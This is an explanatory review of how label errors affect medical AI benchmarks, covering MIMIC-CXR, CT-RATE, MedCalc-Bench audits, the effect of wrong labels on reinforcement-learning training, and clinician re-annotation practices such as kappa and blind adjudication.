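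The 1.3% is probably not typical of MIMIC-CXR. About 93% of the sample had the label "no finding", so few of its reports mentioned any abnormality. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues report that nearly half of the "no finding" studies showed cardiomegaly, but exactly half of the whole sample did, so this can't be the rate among "no finding" X-rays in general. The split between denial and omission is more informative, because it suggests that most of the missing labels result from what radiologists wrote or left out, not from the software misreading the reports.

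Radiologists disagree more about images than about reports, so labelling the images directly doesn't remove doubt about the labels. For *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two consultants labelled 650 X-rays from Cambridge and, separately, the matching reports. On four common findings, their agreement (kappa) on the reports was between 0.80 and 0.94. On the images, it was 0.67 for pleural effusion and only 0.15 for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. A senior radiologist resolved the disagreements about images.

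Fytas and colleagues then scored image-reading models against both kinds of label. For atelectasis, the top model on the report labels ranked ninth on the image labels. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the top model on the image labels ranked thirteenth on the report labels. Rankings for pleural effusion, which is easier to recognise without a patient's history, changed much less.

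A report's labels can depend on which section is read. When radiologists labelled 735 MIMIC-CXR studies for the same project, they labelled the detailed Findings section and the Impression separately. The average kappa between the two sections across the four findings was only 0.31. CheXpert uses only the Impression, and this choice can therefore change many labels.

### The Med-PaLM 2 relabelling

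In *Application of Med-PaLM 2 in the refinement of MIMIC-CXR labels*, Park, Sayres and colleagues (2025) tried to make the labels reflect the reports more accurately. The test portion of MIMIC-CXR has 3,269 reports, and they estimated that having three radiologists label every finding could take well over 100,000 annotations. They used Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model from Google, to choose which labels the radiologists should review.

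A keyword search first paired reports with findings they might contain. Med-PaLM 2 then answered two differently worded yes-or-no questions about each search term, and the finding was labeled positive if any answer was yes. These labels matched CheXpert's for roughly half of the pairs. Park and colleagues picked 1,378 of the disagreements for review, focusing on finding positive labels and limiting the radiologists' workload.

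Three radiologists read the reports and labeled each finding as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. All three agreed on 77% of the labels, and a two-to-one majority decided another 21%. A fourth radiologist decided the remaining 2%, where the first three had each chosen a different label. The table shows four of the 11 findings and the overall result.

| Finding | Disputed labels reviewed | Med-PaLM 2 correct | CheXpert correct | Both wrong |
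|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 147 | 130 | 0 | 17 |
| Pleural effusion | 209 | 109 | 64 | 36 |
| Pneumonia | 310 | 130 | 110 | 70 |
| Consolidation | 53 | 14 | 36 | 3 |
| All 11 findings | 1,378 | 906 (66%) | 262 (19%) | 210 (15%) |

The 66% and 19% apply only to the reviewed disagreements, not to either labeller's overall accuracy. Suppose two labellers agree on 9,000 of 10,000 labels and are right every time they agree. If they are right on 66% and 19% of the other 1,000, their overall accuracies are 96.6% and 91.9%. Nobody reviewed the labels on which Med-PaLM 2 and CheXpert agreed, so their real overall accuracy could be higher or lower than in this example.

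Med-PaLM 2 was also at a disadvantage because it could answer only yes or no. In 80% of its mistakes, the radiologists had chosen "uncertain". It might have done better with a prompt that allowed that answer.

The radiologists' labels also depend on the procedure. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes a separate check in which one radiologist labelled 687 reports. The two projects share 263 report-and-finding pairs and agree on fewer than half of them. In 87% of the disagreements, the single radiologist had left the finding as not mentioned. Park and colleagues required their reviewers to choose an answer for every pair, with no default, which may have made omissions less likely. The shared pairs are also unusually hard, because all of them were chosen after two programs had labelled them differently.

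*Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) describes the same revision, which Google made to improve its test labels. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for several models on a test set with radiologist-reviewed labels and on another MIMIC-CXR test set with the original labels. MedGemma 1.5, a small open-weight medical model, had an average F1 of 89.5% on the set with reviewed labels and 41.5% on the set with original labels. Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model of similar size, scored 78.5% and 31.1%.

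Better labels don't account for the whole gap, because the two sets also contain different cases and handle some findings differently. The first set drops findings that the report doesn't mention or describes as uncertain, while the second counts them as negative. Dropping them removes many records on which a model could produce a false positive, which alone would raise F1. The ranking of models also changes. Gemini 3 Flash scores 3.4 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on the first set and 1.6 points lower on the second. Isolating the effect of the labels would require scoring the same answers on the same cases with the labels from before and after the revision.

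### The CT-RATE audit

CT-RATE is a public collection of chest CT scans with reports and labels for 18 abnormalities. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) checked these labels with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that has since been replaced. After removing duplicates and 12 reports blocked by a content filter, they had 24,434 reports and 439,812 labels. GPT-5.4 used the report text to label each abnormality as present or absent, counting uncertain findings as present and unmentioned ones as absent.

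GPT-5.4 agreed with 96.4% of the existing labels. It flagged the other 3.6%, about 15,900 labels, and nearly a third of those were for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes). GPT-5.4 and the existing labels differed on lymphadenopathy in 20.6% of reports, while the next highest rate for any finding was 7.3%. Some reports mentioned only small lymph nodes, which the existing labels counted as disease, and others used the abbreviation "LAP".

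Radiologists reviewed 200 of the flagged labels against the reports:

| Flagged labels reviewed | GPT-5.4 correct | CT-RATE correct | Both acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on lymphadenopathy | 91 | 8 | 1 |
| 100 on other findings | 72 | 25 | 3 |

If these shares hold for all the flagged labels, about 12,000 of CT-RATE's labels, or just under 3%, contradict their reports.

The radiologists also labelled all 18 findings in 100 randomly chosen reports, which Park and colleagues' project did not do. Measured against these 1,800 labels, the original CT-RATE labels were 97.6% accurate, GPT-5.4's were 98.4%, and those from a majority vote of GPT-5.4 and two other language models were 98.6%. When GPT-5.4 disagreed with the original labels, the radiologists sided with GPT-5.4 by about three to one or better, but its overall accuracy was less than one percentage point higher, and the confidence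 intervals overlap.

Yamagishi and colleagues did not measure how the corrections would change any model's score, leaving that to future work. The effect on accuracy should be small for most findings but larger for lymphadenopathy. If radiologists would agree with GPT-5.4 on 91% of the disputes, about 19% of the existing lymphadenopathy labels are wrong, and a model whose answers always matched the reports would score no more than about 81%. Even the corrected labels describe the reports, not the scans, so they miss any finding the radiologist left out.

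### Radiologists, rules and language models

Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Who labels best?*, compared people and software on 2,923 CT reports about pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. Radiologists at 14 German hospitals had written the reports with a template of 14 fields, such as whether there was a clot and how much strain it put on the heart. They could edit the text afterwards, so some fields contained words the template didn't allow.

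The rule-based program accepted a field if its text exactly matched a permitted value and passed some consistency checks. Of the 40,922 fields, it marked 146 as missing and 769 as invalid. Fink and colleagues left the missing fields out of the scoring. They also tested 22 language models, eight radiologists who divided the reports among themselves, and a hybrid that used the rules first and sent only the invalid fields to a language model.

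| Method | F1 | Accuracy | Time for all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.81 | 98.5% | Almost none |
| Eight radiologists, pooled | 0.92 | 99.5% | 32.8 hours |
| Falcon3-10b, a language model | 0.98 | 99.5% | Not given here |
| Hybrid, median of 22 versions | 0.99 | 99.8% | 1.0 hour |

The reference standard took the rule-based program's answer as correct for every field the program had accepted. Two more radiologists reviewed only the 769 invalid fields, corrected 647 of them and left 122 as invalid. The accuracy of the rules alone therefore measures little more than the share of fields that these two radiologists didn't change.

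This arrangement favours the hybrid most, because it copies the rules' answer on every accepted field and so is always marked right on about 98% of the test. For example, a radiologist might leave "no embolism" in the template but later add a small clot under "additional findings". If the consistency checks miss the contradiction, the rules accept "no embolism". A language model that reads the whole report and answers "embolism" is then marked wrong, while the hybrid is marked right.

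Fink and colleagues looked for such hidden errors by comparing 400 accepted fields with the eight radiologists' independent labels. All but one matched, and the exception was the radiologist's mistake. This is good evidence that hidden errors are rare, but the sample came only from reports in which the rules had accepted every field, so it excluded the reports where editing had caused trouble. Even with no errors in 400 fields, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75%.

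That is enough to affect the closest comparison, in which the hybrid leads Falcon3-10b by 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. If the rules were wrong on 0.15% of fields, or about 60, and Falcon3-10b was right on all of those, the two would tie. Such errors don't undermine the much larger gap between the rules alone and the language models, because the reference standard already favours the rules.

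The eight radiologists' labels could have provided a fuller check. Their 99.5% accuracy implies only about 200 disagreements with the reference standard across the whole dataset, so someone could have compared each one with the original report.

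## Model-generated answers in a clinical calculation benchmark

Some labels require a calculation, whereas a program that labels X-ray reports only has to find a statement in the text. Doctors routinely use a patient's details to calculate numbers such as a stroke risk score or an estimate of kidney function. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can do the same. It covers 55 calculators listed as popular on MDCalc, a website that many clinicians use. GPT-4 extracted each calculator's inputs from patient notes, and scripts used those inputs to compute the reference labels.

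The notes in MedCalc-Bench are published case reports, exam questions and invented cases, not hospital charts. The benchmark is still useful here because researchers have directly measured how its label errors affect both the scores of already trained models and a model trained on the labels.

### From a patient note to a number

Of the 55 calculators, 36 apply an equation and 19 add up points for the criteria a patient meets. Khandekar and colleagues started from more than 180,000 public notes. GPT-3.5 picked out notes that suited each calculator, GPT-4 extracted the values, and medical professionals verified and corrected them. Twenty-one calculators still had no usable note, so the team created 20 notes for each, using templates for 10 calculators and having clinicians write the notes for the other 11. These 420 invented notes make up 40% of the 1,047 test cases.

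One question asks for the creatinine clearance, an estimate of kidney function, of an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a blood creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. The script computes (140 − 87) × 48 / (72 × 1.4), or 25.24 mL/min. A model's answer is marked correct if it is within 5% of that, between 23.98 and 26.50. Answers that are dates or point scores must match exactly.

GPT-4 had the highest accuracy in the 2024 paper, 50.9% with a solved example in the prompt. Khandekar and colleagues concluded that language models weren't ready for medical calculation.

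### How a calculated label goes wrong

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, first posted December 2025, revised 2026) audits the labels in the original release. The faults it reports include wrong values, wrong scoring rules and questions with no answer.

A wrong value for albumin, a blood protein, affected the label for a 58-year-old man with diabetes and dangerously acidic blood. The question asks for his albumin-corrected anion gap, a measure of unexplained acid in the blood. His note doesn't give an albumin level, and GPT-4 apparently used his hemoglobin instead, 17.1 g/dL, which is impossibly high for albumin. His uncorrected gap is 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, well above normal. The usual correction adds 2.5 × (4 − albumin), which here subtracts 32.75, so the label is −2.75. The medical professionals who verified the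 extracted values evidently missed the error.

Faulty scoring rules are errors in the scripts. Ye and colleagues found that the script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates a patient's level of consciousness, counted one feature twice. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, checked the code for all 55 calculators and reported more than 20 errors. The script for the Charlson Comorbidity Index, a score for chronic illness, contained the misspelling "diease", so it gave no points for liver disease. Another script had two digits of bilirubin's molecular weight swapped.

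A mistake in a script recurs for every patient it applies to, so these errors are systematic. They are also easy to fix, because correcting one line can repair every affected label.

Some questions don't suit the patient. One asks for a woman's blood sodium, corrected for high blood sugar, but her blood sugar was dangerously low, at 33 mg/dL. The script produced an answer of 139.392 even though there was no high blood sugar to correct for.

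Other questions have several defensible answers. Many notes follow a patient over weeks or months, but the questions don't specify whether to calculate the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. Calculation rules also change. Older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a multiplier of 12 to convert methadone doses above 60 mg a day to morphine, so 70 mg of methadone was equivalent to 840 mg of morphine. The current multiplier is 4.7, which gives 329 mg. Ye and colleagues found that some US states still publish the older figures.

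### The three phases of the audit

Ye and colleagues designed the audit to save physicians' time, so software did most of the auditing and physicians reviewed only a small share of the cases.

In the first phase, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with web search, checked each of the 1,047 test labels. It received the note, the question, the label, the extracted values and an explanation of the calculation. It ran five times on each case, and a label counted as a likely error only if at least four runs rejected it. This flagged 279 labels (26.6%) across 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician on the team picked seven of the flagged cases from his own field and agreed with the model on all seven. His agreement is weak support for the model's judgments because he had read its criticism first and checked no labels that had passed.

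In the second phase, the same model calculated the answers from scratch. It saw only the note and the question, and could search the web, run code or answer "unknown". A new label generally required agreement between four of five runs, although three could be enough if a fourth run came close. This produced new labels for 887 cases and left 160 undecided. The new label differed from the old one by more than 5% in 220 cases and was "unknown" in another 66. These 286 cases make up 27.3% of the test set.

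In the third phase, three physicians, all co-authors of the paper, worked out the answers to 50 of the 286 disputed cases without seeing either label. One physician handled each case. The new labels matched the physicians' answers in 37 cases (74%) and the old labels in 10 (20%).

### How many labels are wrong?

Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27.3% of the test labels are probably wrong. This is a reasonable estimate but not a true minimum, because it counts all 286 disputed labels as errors. Physicians sided with the old label in a fifth of the cases they reviewed. At that rate, about 229 of the 286 disputed labels would be wrong, or 22% of the test set.

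The true share could also be higher. The 160 undecided cases are presumably harder than average, and the old and new labels may contain the same unnoticed mistakes. The physicians' comparison was also more lenient than the benchmark's scoring. For point scores below 20, a label one point away from the physician's answer still counted as agreement, but the benchmark gives a model no credit for an answer that is one point off.

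The 26.6% from the first phase is close to the 27.3% from the second, and Ye and colleagues treat this as a sanity check. The check is limited because both figures come from the same model, Gemini. If Gemini misunderstands a scoring rule, it can reject a correct label in the first phase and replace it with a wrong one in the second. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that running Gemini five times removes random errors but not a consistent misunderstanding.

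The 74% and 20% apply only to disputed cases, which Ye and colleagues chose because the old and new labels were far apart. A rough estimate for all 887 relabelled cases requires assuming that the 50 cases are typical of the 286, and that the other 601 labels, on which old and new agree, are all correct. The old labels would then be 74% accurate and the new ones 92%, with about 1 in 12 of the new labels still wrong.

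Ye and colleagues extrapolate the size of the errors in a similar way, and estimate an average relative error of at least 19.8% for the old labels and at most 9.3% for the new. They assume that old and new labels are within 5% of each other in all 761 cases that the second phase didn't flag. But those cases include the 160 undecided ones, which have no new label, so 9.3% isn't a firm upper limit.

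With only one physician per case, the audit can't show how often physicians would disagree with each other. In an unclear case, the physician's answer may be one of several that colleagues would accept.

### What the old labels did to scores

Ye and colleagues gave the 887 cases to four leading models of February 2026, which could use web search and code. The models' answers scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the old labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones.

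The old labels match the new ones in only 601 of the 887 cases, so a model that reproduced every new label would score 67.8% against the old labels. The four models were already close to that figure, which left little room for a higher score. A developer looking at the old scores might have concluded that the models got a third of medical calculations wrong and tried to fix them, although the problem was mostly in the old labels.

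Part of the 16 to 23 point gain could come from errors that the tested models share with Gemini, since shared errors raise a model's score. Most of the gain is probably real, because a perfect model would gain about 17 points from the change of labels, by the rough estimate above. The 23-point gain exceeds that figure, which may be a sign of shared errors or may only reflect how rough the estimate is.

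### "Unknown" as a correct answer

In the original benchmark, every label is a number or a date, so a model that recognises an impossible question always loses the point. Ye and colleagues relabelled the impossible questions "unknown". They argue that a safe system should hand such cases to a person, and that a test should reward this. This seems right for clinical use, where a made-up anion gap could do more harm than a missing one.

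Abstention needs limits, or a model could avoid every hard question. In the new scheme, "unknown" earns a point only if the label is also "unknown", as it is for 7.4% of the 887 cases. Ye and colleagues also use the training prompt to instruct the model to answer "unknown" only when key information is clearly missing and can't reasonably be inferred.

Clinicians may disagree about which inferences are reasonable. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 47-year-old man whose note mentions atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, but apparently not high cholesterol. The question asks for his HEART score, which estimates the risk of a serious heart problem in people with chest pain. The benchmark's answer counts high cholesterol, inferred from the drug, as his third risk factor, which raises his score from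 4 to 5. A stricter reader might not count it. Yang and colleagues' annotators similarly accepted kidney failure on the basis of a drug list.

### Training on wrong answers

Developers also use benchmark labels to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the attempts that earn higher rewards. If the reward depends on matching a wrong label, the model learns to give the wrong answer.

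Ye and colleagues tested how much this matters with two identical copies of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters:

1. They selected 4,593 training cases for which Gemini had produced a new label in the same way as for the test set.
2. For each case, each copy of the model wrote eight answers.
3. A program gave every answer a reward of 0.1 if it was in a readable format and another 0.9 if it matched the label.
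4. Training made answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

One copy of the model was rewarded according to the old labels and the other according to the new labels. The cases, their order, the prompt and all the training settings were the same.

Suppose the training set includes a case like the diabetic man's. Six of the model's eight answers are "unknown", and two are −2.75, the result of mistaking hemoglobin for albumin. With the old label, the two wrong answers score 1.0 each and the other six score 0.1, so the average is 0.325. The wrong answers are 0.675 above average, and training pushes the model towards them. With the new label, the six "unknown" answers score 1.0 each and the two wrong ones score 0.1, so the average is 0.775. The wrong answers are 0.675 below average, and training pushes the model away from them.

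Before training, both copies agreed with the physicians on 28% of the 50 disputed cases. Over the last part of training, agreement averaged 51.9% for the copy trained on new labels and 38.4% for the copy trained on old labels, a gap of 13.5 points. On all 887 test cases, scored against the new labels, the figures were 71.4% and 62.6%, a gap the paper gives as 8.7 points.

The copy of the model trained on the old labels still gained about 10 points on the disputed cases, even though most of the old test labels for those cases were wrong. Ye and colleagues also point out that the 8.7-point gap is much smaller than the share of disputed labels, which suggests that this kind of training can work despite some label errors.

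The 13.5-point gap is the best evidence that training on the new labels improved the model's calculations, because physicians supplied the answers. But it amounts to about seven cases out of 50. The paper's confidence intervals, about 1.5 points either way, appear to describe how much the score varied between checkpoints late in training, not how much it would change with another 50 cases. The old and new labels were also far apart in these cases, so the gap should be smaller on ordinary ones.

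The 8.7-point gap comes from a larger sample, but Gemini produced both the new training labels and nearly all the labels used for scoring. The copy trained on the new labels may have learned some patterns in Gemini's answers along with better calculation, much as Zhang and colleagues' small models may have learned the habits of Beth Israel's nurses. If the gap against physicians' answers were 13.5 points on all 286 disputed cases and zero on the rest, the overall gap would be only about 4.4 points, half of what Ye and colleagues measured. The sample of 50 is too small to give that figure much weight, but it suggests some caution about the 8.7 points.

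Abstention may explain much of the gap too. The old labels never rewarded the answer "unknown", so training on them did not encourage abstention. The new labels rewarded it in 5.7% of training cases. If the copy trained on the new labels learned to abstain whenever it should and the other copy never abstained, this alone would produce a gap of 7.4 points on the 887 cases. Better abstention would still be a benefit of the new labels, but a different one from more accurate arithmetic or extraction.

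Ye and colleagues also tested both copies on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on two later versions of MedCalc-Bench. The copy trained on new labels did better on all three, by 0.9 points on average and at most 1.9. Ye and colleagues suggest that the advantage shrank because a small model has little capacity to transfer what it learned to other tasks. This is plausible for MedQA, but the later versions of MedCalc-Bench require the same kind of calculation as the training cases. The advantage may also have shrunk because the labels in those versions don't come from Ye and colleagues' Gemini process.

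The direction of the effect seems fairly certain, because the copy trained on new labels did better on the 887 cases under all nine combinations of training settings that Ye and colleagues tried. The size of the effect is much less certain because they trained only one model. A larger model that already calculates well might be less affected by the faulty rules, or might learn them more thoroughly.

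### Later versions of the benchmark

The benchmark's developers don't seem to have published a reply to the audit, but they had begun correcting the dataset before the audit appeared. They released versions 1.1 and 1.2 in November 2025, and in December they started a separate edition with its own numbering, MedCalc-Bench-Verified. Version 1.0.7 of that edition, which Zhong and colleagues used in October 2026, is newer than version 1.2 of the original.

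Ye and colleagues welcome the corrections but criticise the release notes, which mention repairs to calculators and the replacement of some unsuitable patient notes but do not explain how labels were revised or how cases were chosen for exclusion. By their count, version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the original test cases and annotations.

The choice of version can change a score more than the choice of model. In January 2026, Anthropic published MedCalc-Bench scores for its Claude models without naming the version. Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce two of them:

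| Model | Published by Anthropic | Version 1.0 | Version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.9% | 50.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.4% | 62.6% | 80.5% |

They infer, probably correctly, that Anthropic used version 1.0, although their own result for Sonnet is 8 points above the published one. On these figures, the smaller Haiku on version 1.2 would appear to beat Sonnet on version 1.0. But the difference between versions doesn't measure the effect of better labels, because most of the questions also changed. Ye and colleagues' comparison on the 887 cases doesn't have this problem.

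Citations don't always show which version of MedCalc-Bench a paper used. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, cites the 2024 MedCalc-Bench paper but describes a set of 1,100 questions, 20 for each calculator. The test set in the 2024 paper has 1,047 questions, so those in *Medmarks* presumably come from a later release.

The Verified edition still had errors when Krohn-Grimberghe examined it in early 2026. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, got 198 of the edition's 1,100 test cases wrong, and the much stronger GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 140 of those. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 19 of the remaining 58 failures to the labels or the scoring, 29 to the model and 10 to ambiguity. A single mismatch in the code for APACHE II, a score for the severity of illness in intensive care, accounted for 10 of the 19. The search covered only cases that both models had failed, so the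 total is not an estimate of all remaining label errors. Krohn-Grimberghe also worked alone and relied heavily on language models to review the code.

Some of the errors on Krohn-Grimberghe's list are differences between versions of a formula. One fix replaces MELD-Na, a score for liver disease, with its successor, MELD 3.0. Whether MELD-Na is wrong depends on which version the question specifies, so a corrected benchmark should state the version of each formula and of the benchmark itself.

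Krohn-Grimberghe mainly argues that the benchmark mostly tests whether models can recall formulas, which doctors look up. Adding the calculator's specification to the prompt raised GLM-4.6V's accuracy on the Verified edition from 51.9% to 81.5%. A low score can therefore reflect a failure to recall a formula, a misread note or a wrong label. But the specifications came from the benchmark's own code, so they may also have included the conventions that the labels follow.

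Zhong and colleagues' system raises the same question. GPT-5.5 wrote a small program for each calculator, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B extracted the values from the notes. The system scored 86.7% on version 1.0.7 of the benchmark, close to the 86.2% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When GPT-5.5 wrote the programs from memory, they matched only 74.5% of the labels, even with the correct values as input. After it looked up the rules online and repaired each program against eight training examples, they matched 94.9%. Looking up the rules should make a program more accurate, but repairing it to match the labels can also copy any mistakes in those labels into the program.

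## What clinician re-annotation adds and where it falls short

In re-annotation, clinicians read the records again and label them for themselves, so they can avoid inheriting the mistakes in old labels. But clinicians overlook findings, disagree with each other and have little time, so the value of their labels depends on how a project organises the work and which records it gives them.

### A sound procedure

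A team that wants clinicians to decide which discharge summaries show pneumonia during the stay should first write down what counts. The 71-year-old man's summary lists "probable pneumonia", which a billing coder must record as pneumonia but a clinician might not. The definition should also say whether a reader may infer pneumonia from an antibiotic and a shadow on an X-ray. Either rule can work, but the labels will mean different things. In *Evaluation of Natural Language Processing for the Identification of Crohn Disease–Related Variables*, specialists followed guidelines that covered uncertain cases and did not allow them to answer "yes" by inference, while Yang and colleagues' annotators could infer a diagnosis from a patient's drugs.

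A pilot shows where the definitions are unclear. *Annotation of Trauma-related Linguistic Features in Psychiatric Electronic Health Records* describes how the team drafted guidelines, tried them on a first set of records, discussed the results and revised the guidelines.

At least two clinicians should then label each record independently, without seeing the old label, the model's answer or each other's work. If that costs too much, they can each label the same random sample of records. In the Crohn disease project, two specialists read 15% of the records at each site. Low agreement on such a sample suggests that the records are hard to interpret or the guidelines are inadequate.

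Clinicians also need an "insufficient evidence" option. Without it they have to guess, and nobody can later tell the guesses from the other labels. The option needs a careful definition. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test of AI advice on cancer treatment, had two oncologists label 50 cases as supported, partially supported, unsupported or lacking sufficient information. One oncologist matched the benchmark's label in every case. The other matched it in 34, including only 1 of the 10 that the benchmark labelled as lacking information. The paper suggests that one oncologist may have applied the definitions strictly while the other judged by preferred clinical practice.

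Dropping uncertain cases from the scoring can bias the result. For diagnostic tests that give unclear results, the US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) suggests reporting performance twice, counting those results once as positive and once as negative. The same approach works for uncertain reference labels.

The last step is adjudication, in which someone settles the disagreements. Ideally, that person is a clinician who took no part in the first round and doesn't know who gave which label. The team should keep the original labels as well as the final ones.

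### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators will sometimes agree by chance, especially when most answers are "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026), in *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, had a senior neurologist and a pre-medical student read 100 clinic notes and mark which of 17 features, such as weakness or tremor, each note described.

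The student marked weakness in 40 notes and the neurologist in 41, and they agreed on 79 of the 100. If each had marked notes at random at those rates, both would have said "yes" in 0.40 × 0.41 = 16.4% of notes and "no" in 0.60 × 0.59 = 35.4%, so chance alone would produce 51.8% agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

kappa = (0.79 − 0.518) / (1 − 0.518) = 0.56

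A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

For hyperreflexia, or overactive reflexes, the student and the neurologist agreed on 94 of 100 notes, but kappa was −0.02. The student had marked one note and the neurologist five, with none in common, so they agreed only on notes that neither had marked. Kappa reveals this problem, but it is unstable for rare features. If the student's one note had been among the neurologist's five, kappa would have been 0.32. Publishing the counts as well therefore helps.

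### Blind labels and approved labels

Clinicians can check a label faster than they can produce one, but accepting a label doesn't mean they would have chosen it. A clinician who sees "pneumonia" as the main diagnosis for the 71-year-old man might accept it, but might write "heart failure" if she had to name the main diagnosis herself. Gaber and colleagues' clinicians rated specialties that Claude had chosen, so their ratings measure how many of those choices they would accept. Blind labelling is needed to measure how many they would have made themselves.

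Seeing an existing label can also bias an annotator's judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found anchoring among crowdworkers who saw a language model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task. The paper leaves open whether specialists would be less susceptible.

Some evidence suggests that a model's drafts have little influence on specialists' labels. In *Digital Registrar*, two pathologists edited a model's drafts of structured data from cancer reports, then labelled 196 cases again without the drafts. Kappa was the same with and without a draft in 72 of 93 comparisons, and the average change was 0.015. However, the pathologists may have remembered some of the drafts, and pathology reports probably state most of these facts plainly, which makes a draft less likely to affect the labels.

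In *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, annotators marked names and other identifying details in 2,100 pathology reports. Starting from a software tool's suggestions saved time and made little difference to the quality of the annotations, but the paper warns that a different tool might reduce quality.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying speakers from text, offers a good compromise. Its annotators made their own judgement before seeing the model's. This keeps the human label independent, while annotators can still use the model's judgement to notice something they overlooked.

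### An annotator who settles the disputes

In the multiple sclerosis study, the neurologist and the student agreed on 1,535 of the 1,700 labels (90.3%). The neurologist then reread the other 165 cases and made the final decision, keeping their own original label in 93 and adopting the student's in 72. Hier and colleagues acknowledge that independent adjudicators would have been better.

The published counts imply that 57 of those 72 were features the student had marked and the neurologist had not. So even a much less experienced second reader can catch many omissions.

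Double labelling can't catch a feature that both people overlook. Nobody reread the 1,535 agreed labels, so a shared omission counted as correct for both annotators and as a false positive for GPT-5.2, the OpenAI model that Hier and colleagues tested on the same notes. This gives the annotators an advantage in any comparison with the model. These figures are calculated from the published counts:

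| | Labels that differ from the reference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist | 72 | 95.8% |
| Student | 93 | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 105 (83 false positives, 22 omissions) | 93.8% |

Hier and colleagues later reviewed the 83 false positives and judged 45 of them likely to be valid. For example, GPT-5.2 had marked weakness and spasticity in a note that mentions "spastic paraparesis" (stiff, weak legs). Another 16 were mistakes with a negation or a resolved symptom, such as marking ataxia (poor coordination) when the note said "no ataxia". The remaining 22 were based on weak or outdated evidence, or on a drug the patient was taking.

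If all 45 are valid, GPT-5.2 made 60 errors instead of 105, which raises its accuracy to 96.5% and its precision from 76% to 89%. But the reviewers saw the model's quoted evidence, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. They also didn't review the model's 22 omissions or the labels on which it matched the reference. Hier and colleagues sensibly left the original scores unchanged.

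### When a third clinician disagrees with two

In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) built a tool for finding important facts missing from AI-written hospital summaries. To create training data, they had GPT-5-mini compare 2.9 million sentences from patients' notes with clinician-written summaries and label each sentence as directly included in the summary, indirectly related to it or unrelated.

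Two clinicians checked this silver standard by independently labelling 300 of the sentences without seeing the model's labels. They differed on 57 (19%), and their kappa was 0.65 when near misses counted as partial agreement. In 33 of the 57, one clinician chose "not related" and the other chose "indirectly related". GPT-5-mini matched each clinician on about 70% of the sentences.

A third annotator, again working blind, then labelled the 115 sentences on which the two clinicians and the model did not all agree. In 58 of these, the clinicians had agreed with each other but not with the model. The third annotator agreed with the model on 26 of the 58. A project that stopped after two matching labels would have counted all 58 as model errors.

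Lin and colleagues conclude that most of these sentences fall between two labels, which seems plausible. But the third annotator saw none of the 185 unanimous sentences, so there is no baseline for how often this person would have disagreed with a label the others agreed on.

The clinicians' labels also reversed the ranking of two systems. Lin and colleagues compared their tool with GPT-5-mini, which they asked to judge how likely a clinician was to include each sentence. They used the AUROC, the chance that a system ranks a sentence that belongs in the summary above one that doesn't. On the 300 sentences, the tool scored 0.842 and GPT-5-mini 0.819 against the silver labels, but against the clinicians' labels the tool scored 0.820 and GPT-5-mini 0.857. The tool was trained on silver labels, which probably gave it an advantage on them. The reversal casts doubt on the tool's lead, but neither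 difference is statistically significant, so 300 sentences were too few to show which system is better.

In a final test, two clinicians reviewed possible omissions from 25 AI-written summaries, 250 found by the tool and 250 by a system that used GPT-5-mini to score importance. Both clinicians confirmed 71 of the tool's candidates and 17 of the other system's. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the tool's and 83 of the other system's. The tool found 2.8 real omissions per summary if both clinicians must confirm each one, or 5.6 if one confirmation is enough.

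Each candidate omission came with a short explanation written by a language model, which may have influenced the clinicians. Lin and colleagues included no control items, such as facts that the summary covered, so they couldn't measure how often the clinicians confirmed a false omission. The comparison between the systems is more reliable than the absolute numbers because both systems' candidates came with explanations.

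### One reader per note

*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 language models on 380 notes. The models had to identify which of 29 conditions, such as diabetes or depression, each note showed. There were 11,020 reference labels, one for each condition in each note. A medical student labelled the 180 notes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a first-year radiology resident labelled the 200 from MIMIC. A senior radiologist gave guidance and spot-checked the work.

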